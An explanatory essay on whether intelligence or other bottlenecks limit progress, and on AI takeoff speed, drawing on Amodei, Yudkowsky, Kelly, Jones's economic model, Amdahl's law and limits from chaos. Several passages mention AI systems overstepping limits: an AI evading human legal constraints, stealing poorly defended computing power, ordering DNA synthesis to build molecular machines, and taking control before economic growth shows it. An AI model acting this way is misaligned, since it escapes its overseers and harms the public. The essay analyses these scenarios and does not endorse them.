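# Is intelligence the bottleneck? Which problems more thinking can speed up, and what that means for AI takeoff

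## The question, the two answers and the terms

How quickly very capable AI would change the world depends in part on what holds progress back today. One answer is that most problems stay unsolved because too few able people have had enough time to think about them. If so, machines that think well, fast and in great numbers could clear much of the backlog within months. The other answer is that most problems are held up by the need for experiments, equipment, data, legal changes or other people's agreement, so more thinking soon stops helping. This argument goes back to the 1960s. The right answer almost certainly differs from task to task.

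Extra thinking can speed up some tasks far more than others, and checking a proof and testing a drug are near the two extremes. A mathematician checking a proof has everything she needs on the page. If she thinks twice as fast, she finishes in half the time, and if the proof divides into ten separate lemmas, ten colleagues can check one each. A company testing a drug has to give it to patients and wait. Cleverer staff may pick a better compound or design a smaller trial, but their thinking doesn't make the patients' bodies respond sooner. If a programme takes one year of thought and four of waiting, even infinitely fast thought only shortens it from five years to four.

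A bottleneck is an input so scarce relative to the others that adding more of the others barely raises output. Economists call inputs that need each other complements, and inputs that can stand in for each other substitutes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, applied these terms to AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His example of complements is an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. He proposed asking what "marginal returns to intelligence" any task has, meaning how much faster or better it gets done with a little more thinking and everything else held fixed. The return is high for the proof but close to zero for the drug once its trial has begun.

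Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier suggested a rough way to tell the cases apart. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he pointed out that astronomers and high-energy physicists schedule every minute of their instruments' time, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still be held up by telescope time. But most laboratories shut down when the researchers go home to sleep, and he inferred that in most fields the researchers' thinking sets the pace. That inference is weaker than it looks, because cultures in a biology laboratory keep growing overnight, and the researchers may be waiting for them to grow.

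### Cognitive labour: quality, speed and number

Cognitive labour is thinking work of any kind, done by people or AI systems. It can grow in quality, so that a reasoner solves problems lesser reasoners never would, in speed, so that a reasoner reaches the same conclusions sooner, and in the number of workers, so that more thinking happens at once. Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes all three: the system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and runs as millions of copies that can work separately or together. He summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

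The three are poor substitutes for one another. Speed helps with steps that have to follow one another, and extra workers mostly do not. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, as Yudkowsky put it, and Intel has not tried to produce chip generations twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers. Numbers help when the work divides, and even then people lose much of the benefit in talking to one another. Yudkowsky's illustration is a chess game of 1999 in which Garry Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. The team played well above the level of its best members, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. (Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions, which, as Yudkowsky later noted, weakens the example.)

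How much millions of AI copies would add therefore depends on why large groups of people do so badly. Yudkowsky thought the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He blamed human institutions and how little people can convey through speech, which might not limit AI systems that can copy skills directly from one to another. He conceded that he was judging most fields from a great distance. If the real reason is that discoveries have to build on earlier ones, a million copies will have to wait for those earlier discoveries, as human scientists do.

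The number of minds still matters a lot to people who doubt that the quality of minds can rise much further. In July 2026, the economist Noah Smith allowed on his blog Noahpinion that individual human intelligence might already be near the point of diminishing returns. He still expected large gains, because a society can build more data centres and robots whenever it chooses to invest in them, while the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate. He compared this to suddenly finding a way to manufacture more land in any city.

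### Two extremes and five limits

Amodei set out his position by rejecting two others. On one extreme view, superior intelligence improves itself and solves every scientific, engineering and operational problem almost at once, transforming the world in seconds or days. He answered that even a country of geniuses would have to build hardware and run biological experiments. At the other extreme, real-world data or social factors already limit technological progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence adds very little. He found this equally implausible, since he could think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would make much faster progress, particularly if they could direct work in the physical world as well as analyse it. He expected a mixture that varies by field, and offered a list of five factors that limit intelligence or complement it:

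- Speed of the outside world: cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and when each experiment builds on the last, a project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
- Need for data: particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and superintelligent physicists might do little better until someone built a bigger accelerator.
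- Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system small errors compound so quickly that an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little.
- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments hold back even technologies that work, among which he counted nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy.

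Amodei called the list a guess, and its items overlap. He described physical laws, for example, as a starker version of the limit on speed. Unlike the other limits, the human constraints bind only an AI system that respects them. A system indifferent to law or to harming people would still face the other four limits but could try to evade this one. The list may therefore not reassure someone who worries about catastrophe, even if it reassures someone who worries about the pace of medicine.

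Four of the five limits may also loosen with time. Amodei argued that intelligence is heavily bottlenecked at first but increasingly "routes around" the bottlenecks, except for physical laws, which are absolute. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger accelerator, or improve how clinical trials work. Yudkowsky had given an economic reason to expect this. Laboratories have had little reason to develop faster instruments while slow human brains were the limiting factor, but once instruments become the limiting factor, a rational investor will fund them. He also gave the counterargument that new instruments take far longer to build than new software takes to write, so progress can still be slow for years even if the investment goes to the right place. Both points seem correct, so the length of the delay still has to be worked out for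 each limit.

### From the intelligence explosion to "thinkism"

The case for very rapid change begins with the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the passage at length in *Technological Singularity* (1993), including Good's forecast that such a machine would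 more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

Good's argument shows that improvements can feed further improvements, but not that each round yields enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky tried to fill this gap with an analogy to nuclear physics, where k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. A chain reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. For AI, the counterpart of k is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", the further improvement an AI system gets from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky sketched three cases: a fizzle, with k below 1; a combustion, with k just above 1, which would look like faster economic growth; and an explosion, with k far above 1.

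The comparison also shows how a delay can slow growth. In Enrico Fermi's reactor of 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, as fission products decayed. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky suggested that the time needed to build sensors and machines might slow AI progress, as the late neutrons slowed the reactor. He used the reactor to explain the question and said it was not evidence for an answer.

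Yudkowsky's evidence came mainly from evolution. Hominid brains grew only about fourfold over five million years, yet the gain in ability was very large, so better minds do not seem to require exponentially more resources. People also could never use the gains from agriculture or science to enlarge their own brains, whereas an AI system could. Both observations concern how hard it is to make a better mind, and are much weaker evidence about how fast that mind could change the world. On speed, Yudkowsky relied on a scenario in which the AI works out how to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines, so that it never needs human factories. AI systems have since become good enough at predicting protein structures that the makers of AlphaFold won a Nobel Prize. Molecular machines of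 that kind have not followed, but AlphaFold is a specialised tool, so this does not show what a general superintelligence could do with the same knowledge.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, had attacked an almost identical scenario in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking cleverly enough, which he traced to a confusion between intelligence and work. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it does not contain the data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would, he wrote, learn nothing new without a collider. He expected "not much" to happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

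Kelly's argument is strong against change within days but weaker against change within a decade. He partly conceded this, since he hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly and expected it to ask questions that no human would. He also claimed more in the collider sentence than he showed. Yudkowsky thought smarter scientists might get more out of existing measurements. Much of the disagreement depends on how much more, which is an empirical question.

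In a more recent and more specific version of the fast scenario, general superintelligence arrives shortly after AI systems take over AI research. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes this as almost the default story of AI progress. Reed doubts the story, but several AI companies now plan around it.

### Three measures of takeoff

Takeoff usually means the transition from AI at about human level to either AI far beyond that level or a world transformed by AI. Those two outcomes may come years apart, and people who argue about whether takeoff will be fast or slow are often measuring different things.

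Some writers measure takeoff by AI capability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called takeoff fast if this takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, according to the research group AI Impacts. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured from an earlier point, when AI is still below human level but already has a large impact. He estimated about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten. This report uses "software takeoff" to mean rapid improvement from better algorithms alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

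A second measure is economic output. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is relative here, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, output would take about 23 years to double.

Another measure is how long the stock of robots, factories or power stations takes to double. An industrial takeoff is rapid growth of that stock once machines can build more machines with little human labour.

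Economic output can change more slowly or more suddenly than AI capabilities do. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that AI systems might take control of the world before economic growth accelerates at all, so output figures would give no warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a case in which AI improves gradually for years while it makes up a tiny part of the economy, and output jumps only when that part overtakes the rest.

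One person can therefore consistently expect a fast takeoff in capability and a slow one in physical production. A developer who finds a better algorithm can run the improved system on the chips it already owns, and that system can start looking for the next algorithm straight away. Doubling the number of robots requires metal, machine tools, electricity and buildings, which all take time to supply however good the plans are. Amodei holds roughly this view. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, probably with AI's help, but he expects other factors to limit the effect on science and the economy, so that the transformation he hopes for in medicine and elsewhere takes five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

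AI capability and economic output visibly diverged in 2026. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, Smithsonian Magazine reported. Noahpinion contrasted such results with daily life, which had hardly changed. Most people used AI every day, yet productivity growth was decent but unremarkable, employment had seen no great disruption, and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade before. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blamed bottlenecks such as governance, while the AI researcher François Chollet conjectured that intelligence itself has an upper bound and that further gains near it are small. A few months of statistics showing little change cannot distinguish these two explanations from a third possibility, that firms have not had time to put the new systems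 to work.

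## How a bottleneck limits the gain from more intelligence

Suppose a project takes ten months, with six spent thinking and four spent waiting for test results. If the researchers think twice as fast, the project takes seven months. If they think ten times as fast, it takes 4.6 months, and at a hundred times as fast, 4.06. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the four months of waiting, so faster thinking can't make the project more than 2.5 times as fast.

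This is an instance of Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors would do nothing for the parts of a program that have to run in sequence. Let p be the share of the original time that goes on the part that gets faster, and s the number of times faster it gets. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 0.6. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 1/0.4, or 2.5. Most of the time saved comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, which saves 5.4 months. Any further increase can save at most another 0.6 months.

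The law assumes that the four months of waiting are fixed. That is a safer assumption for computers than for research, because researchers can sometimes redesign a project so that it needs fewer tests, while a processor doesn't rewrite the program it runs. If researchers halved the waiting to two months, the maximum speedup from faster thinking would rise from 2.5 times to 5 times. Much of the dispute over the value of intelligence is about how often researchers could redesign projects in this way.

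### The parameter θ

Economists use a more general formula, in which the strength of the bottleneck can vary. Suppose an outcome depends on many equally important tasks, and call the output of each task r. Raise each r to the power θ, take the ordinary average, and raise the result to the power 1/θ:

output = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here θ is the complementarity parameter, the number that sets how strongly the scarcest input holds back the rest. Take two tasks, analysis and experiment, each with an output of 1. The formula then gives 1 whatever θ is. Now let analysis improve while experiments stay as they are:

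| θ | Kind of average | Output if analysis improves 100-fold | Output if analysis improves without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50.5 | No ceiling |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 10 | No ceiling |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 1 |

At θ = 1 the tasks are perfect substitutes, and enough analysis makes up for any lack of experiments. At θ = 0 the formula divides by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, which for two tasks is the square root of their product. Better analysis always helps here, but doubling the output takes four times as much analysis. At θ = −1 the formula is a harmonic mean, and the output can never pass 2, however good the analysis gets. Amdahl's law is also a harmonic mean, with each part of the work weighted by the time it originally took.

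Any θ below zero caps the gain, but the cap may be too high to matter. For two equal tasks, the cap is a factor of 2 at θ = −1, 4 at θ = −0.5 and 1,024 at θ = −0.1. Showing that intelligence will soon stop helping therefore requires showing that θ is well below zero, not just negative.

### Jones's model of research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, used this formula to work out how much AI could speed up research. He considers a laboratory that spends a fixed budget to make as much progress as possible towards a goal, which could be as narrow as finding one protein's structure or as broad as lengthening human life. People can do every task, and machines, which include telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. The laboratory uses a machine wherever it gets more output per dollar that way than from a person. The rate of progress then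 depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and θ.

If machines account for a third of spending, making them 1 per cent more productive speeds up progress by about a third of 1 per cent. Jones starts from one third because labour makes up about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD figures. Large improvements speed up progress by less than this rule implies, because machines take up less of the budget as they get better. With θ at −1, his formula gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times if machines become ten times as productive, about 2.0 if they become a hundred times as productive, and 2.25 if they become infinitely productive.

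Even 2.25 overstates the likely gain, since much of the non-labour third pays for buildings, materials and instruments that software cannot replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, infinite productivity at those tasks would speed up productivity growth 1.44 times, from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year. The long-run effect would still be large. Jones calculates that living standards would then reach 50 times today's level in 150 years. At 1.8 per cent they would reach about 15 times.

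The figures become much larger if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, handing over 25 per cent of the human tasks raises the ceiling to 4 times, and handing over 90 per cent raises it to 225 times. Jones calls AI "transformative" if it speeds up progress tenfold, which is at the low end of estimates of how much growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. In his model, a laboratory can't reach a tenfold speedup without handing over slightly more than half of its human tasks, however good the machines are. Beyond that point, the more tasks it hands over, the less productive the machines need to be. They have to become about 100 times as productive if they take over 60 per cent of the human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if they take over 80 per cent.

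Jones applied this to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If θ is −1 and more than half of what researchers do must happen outside a computer, millions of brilliant AI systems would not speed up research tenfold. He therefore expects the effect to differ between fields. It could be enormous in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is thinking, but modest in drug development or particle physics.

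Automating more tasks does not by itself produce a large speedup either. Suppose machines now do half of all research tasks and then take over the rest, but with no greater advantage over people than they already have. Progress would again speed up by only 2.25 times, even though no human bottleneck would remain.

### Why Jones's figures are higher than Amdahl's

Amdahl's law gives a lower figure for the case in which all the machine tasks become instant. If those tasks are a third of the work, the speed-up is 1/(2/3), or 1.5, while Jones gets 2.25. The difference arises because the laboratory can move its money. It no longer needs to spend anything noticeable on machines, so it shifts that third of the budget to the tasks that people do. Those tasks get 1.5 times as much money and produce 1.5 times as much, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. When θ is −1, each of Jones's ceilings is the square of the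 figure from Amdahl's law:

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Speed-up if the money stays where it was | Speed-up if the money moves to the slow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 15 | 225 |

The larger figures are right only if the laboratory can buy more of the slow task at the old price. To get 225, it has to spend 15 times as much on the tenth of tasks that people still do. It would have to move all its researchers to those tasks and hire 50 per cent more. Jones assumes that researchers are equally good at every task and that their wages don't change. He defends fixed wages by arguing that research is only about 3 per cent of the economy, but if AI left people throughout the economy with the same few tasks at the same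 time, the price of those tasks would probably rise.

Yudkowsky gave an example in which moving the money to the bottleneck doesn't increase output. Every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of labour, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second takes two, and so on, so nine meals take 45 + 9 = 54 units. If buns become free, that frees nine units, but the tenth hot dog takes ten, so there are still only nine meals. Research has tasks that get harder in this way, and waiting times that money can't shorten. The lower figures are the better guide for those tasks.

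The figure of 225 also assumes that telescopes, centrifuges and buildings become infinitely productive along with the AI. If they make up half of the spending on machines and become no more productive, the same formula gives about 18. That would still be a very large acceleration, but much of the difference between a research boom and an explosion comes from this assumption.

### How strong are the bottlenecks in research?

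All these results depend on θ. If machines account for a third of spending, making them infinitely productive would make progress 1.8 times as fast when θ is −2, 2.25 times as fast at −1, 3.4 times at −0.5 and about 86 times at −0.1.

Jones bases his choice of −1 mainly on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a formula of this kind separately to hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found θ below zero in all of them, and about −1 in the median field. However, they measured how output changed when the people on a project changed, not when the machines did. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote but says the same principles apply.

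They may apply, but he is extrapolating a long way. The researchers in any field differ from one another far less than today's machines differ from infinitely productive ones, and a θ that fits small differences need not fit enormous ones. People on a team can also hold one another back in ways that have no obvious counterpart when a machine improves, such as when a careless colleague makes errors that the others have to find. The study is good evidence that research has bottlenecks, but much weaker evidence on how high the ceiling is. θ may also differ in AI research, where the scarce input could be computing power.

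One of two quick tests Jones offers as further support is whether a single mistake ruins the whole result, as it can when engineers design a rocket. If it does, θ is zero or lower. But this test can't establish that there is a ceiling, because when θ is exactly zero, a failed task still reduces output to zero, but as long as no task fails, improving some of them can raise output without limit.

The other test is to check whether progress sped up greatly after people became vastly better at some task. Jones says that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him his whole life, while his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up by anything close to that much. He makes the same point about telescopes and microscopes, which far exceed human eyesight, and about AlphaFold, which has not greatly sped up drug design as a whole.

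These examples don't show that θ is as low as −1. A lifetime is about 40 million minutes. Suppose calculation used to be 5 per cent of an economist's work. At θ = −1, even instant calculation would speed up economics by only about 11 per cent. At θ = 0, a 40-million-fold improvement would speed it up by 2.4 times. Nobody measures progress in economics well enough to rule out a 2.4-fold speedup, especially if the problems were getting harder over the same period. The example does count strongly against values of θ well above zero.

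Jones suggests that researchers could measure θ more directly with AI benchmarks. PaperBench, for example, asks AI systems to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. An experimenter could vary performance on some of the tasks and measure the effect on the whole replication. Jones also warns that ordinary benchmark scores can mislead. The percentage of questions answered correctly is an arithmetic mean, which treats tasks as perfect substitutes. A system that scores 90 per cent may be of little use in work where one error in ten tasks ruins the result.

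### The workaround argument

The main objection to these ceilings is that researchers can change how they pursue a goal. It can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. The list of tasks that leads to a goal is not fixed.
2. Finding a way round a slow task is itself a thinking problem.
3. Better thinkers find more ways round.

If all three are true, more intelligence speeds up the fast part of the work and also shrinks the slow part, so a ceiling calculated from today's tasks would be too low.

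Yudkowsky saw a difference between an AI system facing a bottleneck and Fermi's reactor, where the uranium does nothing to counteract a neutron-absorbing rod. An economist expects a rational agent to overcome an obstacle, bypass it or reorganise its activities around it. Depending on its goals, the agent might commit crimes such as stealing poorly defended computing power.

The workaround argument is compatible with Jones's formula. In his terms, a workaround often amounts to an increase in the share of tasks that machines can do, and his figures show how much that share matters. He holds the share fixed while machine productivity goes to infinity, then varies the share separately, whereas people who make the workaround argument think the two rise together. Jones allows for this in a footnote, where he imagines that a machine exists for every task but is useless at many of them. As the machines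 improve, more of them become worth using, so the share rises without a separate assumption. He leaves this version out of his main calculations. The disagreement is therefore about how fast the share would rise as AI gets smarter, which his model doesn't predict.

The list of research tasks changes. A biologist who needs a protein's shape once had to measure it, but can now often use a prediction from AlphaFold. New tools can also create new work for people, such as checking software or deciding which of many results to follow up. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers radically improved key tasks in particle physics, while people still did a large share of the important ones. Researchers who get around one bottleneck may therefore face a new one.

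Finding a way around a bottleneck also takes more than thinking, because someone has to build the new tool and show that it works. To train and test AlphaFold, its developers needed many thousands of protein structures that biologists had already measured. Yudkowsky accepted that the available tools matter. He thought that even a superintelligence might need a while to build advanced technology if it arrived in the thirteenth century with no knowledge of physics or chemistry. He found such a delay less plausible today, given existing laboratories and data. He suggested imagining "an entire human civilization in a locked box", working at high speed on every possible route to faster tools.

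Better thinkers can find more ways around a bottleneck only if more ways exist. If every route to a goal contains a slow step, even the best thinker can only choose the quickest route. This will be true of some goals and not others, and nobody can tell which just by looking at the routes people have tried so far.

Organisations may also have little reason to look for distant solutions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that innovate by combining ideas, either from neighbouring fields, which is easier, or from distant ones, which is riskier but more valuable if it works. The model sets θ at 0, so there is no hard ceiling. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors replace each innovation sooner, which leaves less time to profit from it. Under some conditions, firms become more ambitious as AI takes over more research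 tasks, but past a threshold they go back to smaller improvements.

This is a theoretical result, but Bazzichi and colleagues cite some evidence that AI can narrow research. Hao and co-authors studied papers published between 1980 and 2025 and found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5 per cent. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so AI may not explain all of the difference in output. The narrowing is also small, but if the same pressures apply to much more capable systems, some ways round a bottleneck could go unused even though AI could find them.

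### Humans and chimpanzees

Intelligence can get round a bottleneck, as humans did when they invented farming. An observer who had seen only chimpanzees might have concluded that the number of fruit trees and the time it takes to walk between them limit how much an ape can eat. With those inputs and a θ of −1, the formula would predict that a much cleverer ape would eat only a little better.

Yudkowsky discussed several reasons why comparing humans with chimpanzees might exaggerate the value of a better brain. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and have language, so their knowledge builds up across many people and centuries. The more an achievement such as nuclear weapons is due to population size and writing, the less it is due to the individual brain. If most of the gain came from being able to accumulate knowledge at all, it may have been a one-time gain that AI can't repeat.

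He replied that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly between brains, so communication is worth little without intelligence. He added that humans might be only just past the threshold, given how much more easily AI systems could share skills.

Yudkowsky saw that the second reply is open to question, because the step from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little may matter far more than the step from a little to a lot. Even if a thousand people who keep 1 per cent of one another's discoveries could overtake a hundred million who keep none, a thousand who keep everything might not overtake a hundred million who keep 1 per cent. He mentioned the printing press as evidence on the other side, because it seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had, long after people had begun to accumulate knowledge.

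Another possible one-time gain is generality. If humans can already understand anything that can be understood, a better mind might reach the same conclusions sooner but no new ones. Yudkowsky thought this argument much weaker. Some people can't learn linear algebra. Such a person could in principle simulate a great mathematician step by step, given endless paper, but they still wouldn't understand the subject. He was willing to believe that humans had crossed some important thresholds, but was "extremely skeptical" that none remained.

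That seems reasonable, and it supports the premise that better thinkers find more ways round a bottleneck. But the comparison with chimpanzees is much less useful for predicting speed. People lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, and Yudkowsky himself thought the obvious difference between the two periods was time. An AI would start with everything people have already discovered and might think far faster, so it should need less time than they did, but we can't work out how much less from the comparison with chimpanzees.

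### The short run and the long run

Part of the disagreement comes from considering different lengths of time. If the price of petrol doubles, drivers can do little this month except drive less, but over ten years they can buy different cars or move closer to work. Similarly, a laboratory in the middle of a study has a fixed plan and equipment, so θ may well be −1 or lower. Over a decade it can redesign its studies, buy other instruments or try another approach, so the effective θ should be closer to zero and could even be above it. An estimate from short-run data can therefore be right about the next year and still understate what is possible over twenty years.

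Jones also distinguishes a short run from a longer run, but his distinction concerns how discoveries affect later progress rather than whether researchers can replace a slow task. His figures describe the initial jump in the rate of progress, before new discoveries have accumulated. After that, progress may become harder because researchers have used up the easier ideas, or easier because discoveries open up new possibilities. He cites evidence that each further percentage gain has become harder to achieve in both economic growth and computer chips, so he expects part of the initial acceleration to fade. Over a decade, researchers might get around several bottlenecks and also find that the remaining problems are harder.

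*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives a simple example of a bottleneck that lasts for decades and then disappears. Moravec's paradox is that perception and movement come easily to people but take far more computation than reasoning. Bara assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of thinking, and that the supply of computing grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines could then do all the thinking after about 12 years and all the physical work after about 92.

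The inputs are rough guesses, and the dates depend heavily on them. If computing doubled every year instead, the physical bottleneck would last about 27 years from the start. If no amount of computing could replace the physical work, it would last forever. Bazzichi and colleagues mention a more elaborate model of a whole economy, by Davidson and co-authors. In that model, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In both models, how fast machines take over the remaining tasks matters more than how good they are at the tasks they already do.

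The history of economics gives some idea of how long the short run can last. Economists have had cheap computing for decades, and good reasons to look for ways around their other obstacles. Many now study records of millions of people, which would have been useless to someone calculating by hand. But these projects have their own slow steps. Jones describes how an economist who wants to use US administrative data has to propose the project, get approval from the Census Bureau, work through a Research Data Center and complete a disclosure process. Faster calculation does little to shorten any of these steps.

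This example is evidence against the idea that a huge improvement in one kind of thinking quickly removes the other bottlenecks. It is weaker evidence about general superintelligence, because the people looking for ways around those bottlenecks had ordinary human abilities. A much better thinker might have found a way to answer the same questions from public data, or might have waited just as long for approval.

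## Noise, chaos and hard computation

The bottlenecks described so far are shortages of something other than intelligence, such as test results, machines or official approval. On some problems, better thinking may stop helping even when nothing else is missing, because the best possible answer is hardly better than the one people already have. For example, nobody can correctly predict much more than half of a long run of fair coin tosses, however clever they are.

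Irreducible error is the part of a prediction error that no reasoner could remove with the information available. Suppose that, given everything anyone can find out today, a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster gives q, then:

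expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who puts the chance at 80 per cent adds 0.01 to it, for a total of 0.22. A perfect reasoner could remove only that 0.01, or less than 5 per cent of the forecaster's expected error.

The first term stays at 0.21 only while the information stays the same. Someone with a good private poll might know that the chance is really 95 per cent, which cuts the irreducible error to about 0.05. People can therefore easily mistake a shortage of facts, or a failure to look for them, for a limit on what anyone could know.

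More intelligence might stop helping for three main reasons: randomness, chaos, and problems whose exact solution needs an infeasible amount of computation. Randomness is the simplest. According to standard quantum mechanics, nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. But of a million such atoms, about half will decay within one half-life, and the number will rarely differ from 500,000 by more than 2,000. This kind of randomness rules out predicting single events but has little effect on predictions of the total.

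### Chaos and the weather

A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. It may follow fixed laws with no randomness, but a forecaster never knows its present state exactly.

Suppose that an error doubles every two days and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size. Halving the initial error then extends the forecast by two days. Measurements a thousand times finer extend it by about twenty days, because the error can double about ten more times (2¹⁰ is 1,024) before it reaches that size. Measurements a million times finer extend it by about forty days, and extending it by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times finer. A better thinker can improve a poor forecasting model or make better use of the measurements, but once the model is perfect, only finer measurements help.

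The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small patterns grow faster than errors in large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz worked out the consequences in *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969). An error about one cloud spreads to the surrounding clouds, then to the storm they belong to, and each step takes longer than the one before. Suppose the last step, from patterns half the size of a storm system to the whole system, takes five days. A standard theory of turbulence implies that each smaller step takes about 0.63 times as long as the next larger one. If meteorologists keep halving the size of the smallest pattern they can measure, they can forecast 5 days further ahead, then 3.1, then 2.0, then 1.2, and the total never passes 13.5 days.

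The five days are only an illustration. Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead, provided that small-scale motions carry enough of the energy. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that weather forecasts become random at about 15 days.

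AI has made forecasts within that range more accurate and greatly reduced the computation needed to produce them. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned from decades of past weather. GraphCast beat the European weather centre's main single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. These gains are large, but they didn't extend the range of forecasts by weeks.

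*Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) suggests that useful weather forecasts may be possible further ahead. Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts matched what later happened, and the forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. However, the adjustments require already knowing the later weather, and some of them probably corrected faults in the model rather than errors in the measurements. Selz and Craig (2023) found that a similar model, Pangu-Weather, fails to reproduce the fast early growth of very small errors, a fault that would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

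People can sometimes control a system they can't predict. A pilot can't predict every gust but can correct for each one as it comes. Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the 1980s, NASA used little fuel to send an old satellite to a comet, relying on small manoeuvres and repeated passes by the Moon. But steering requires frequent measurements and some way to push the system, so it hasn't yet worked for hurricanes.

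### Problems too large to compute

A reasoner can also have all the information and still fail to solve a problem, because working out the answer takes more computing power than anyone has. The error in such cases isn't irreducible in the strict sense, since the information determines the answer.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With the classic exact method, each extra city roughly doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more cities. The problem is NP-hard. If the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size.

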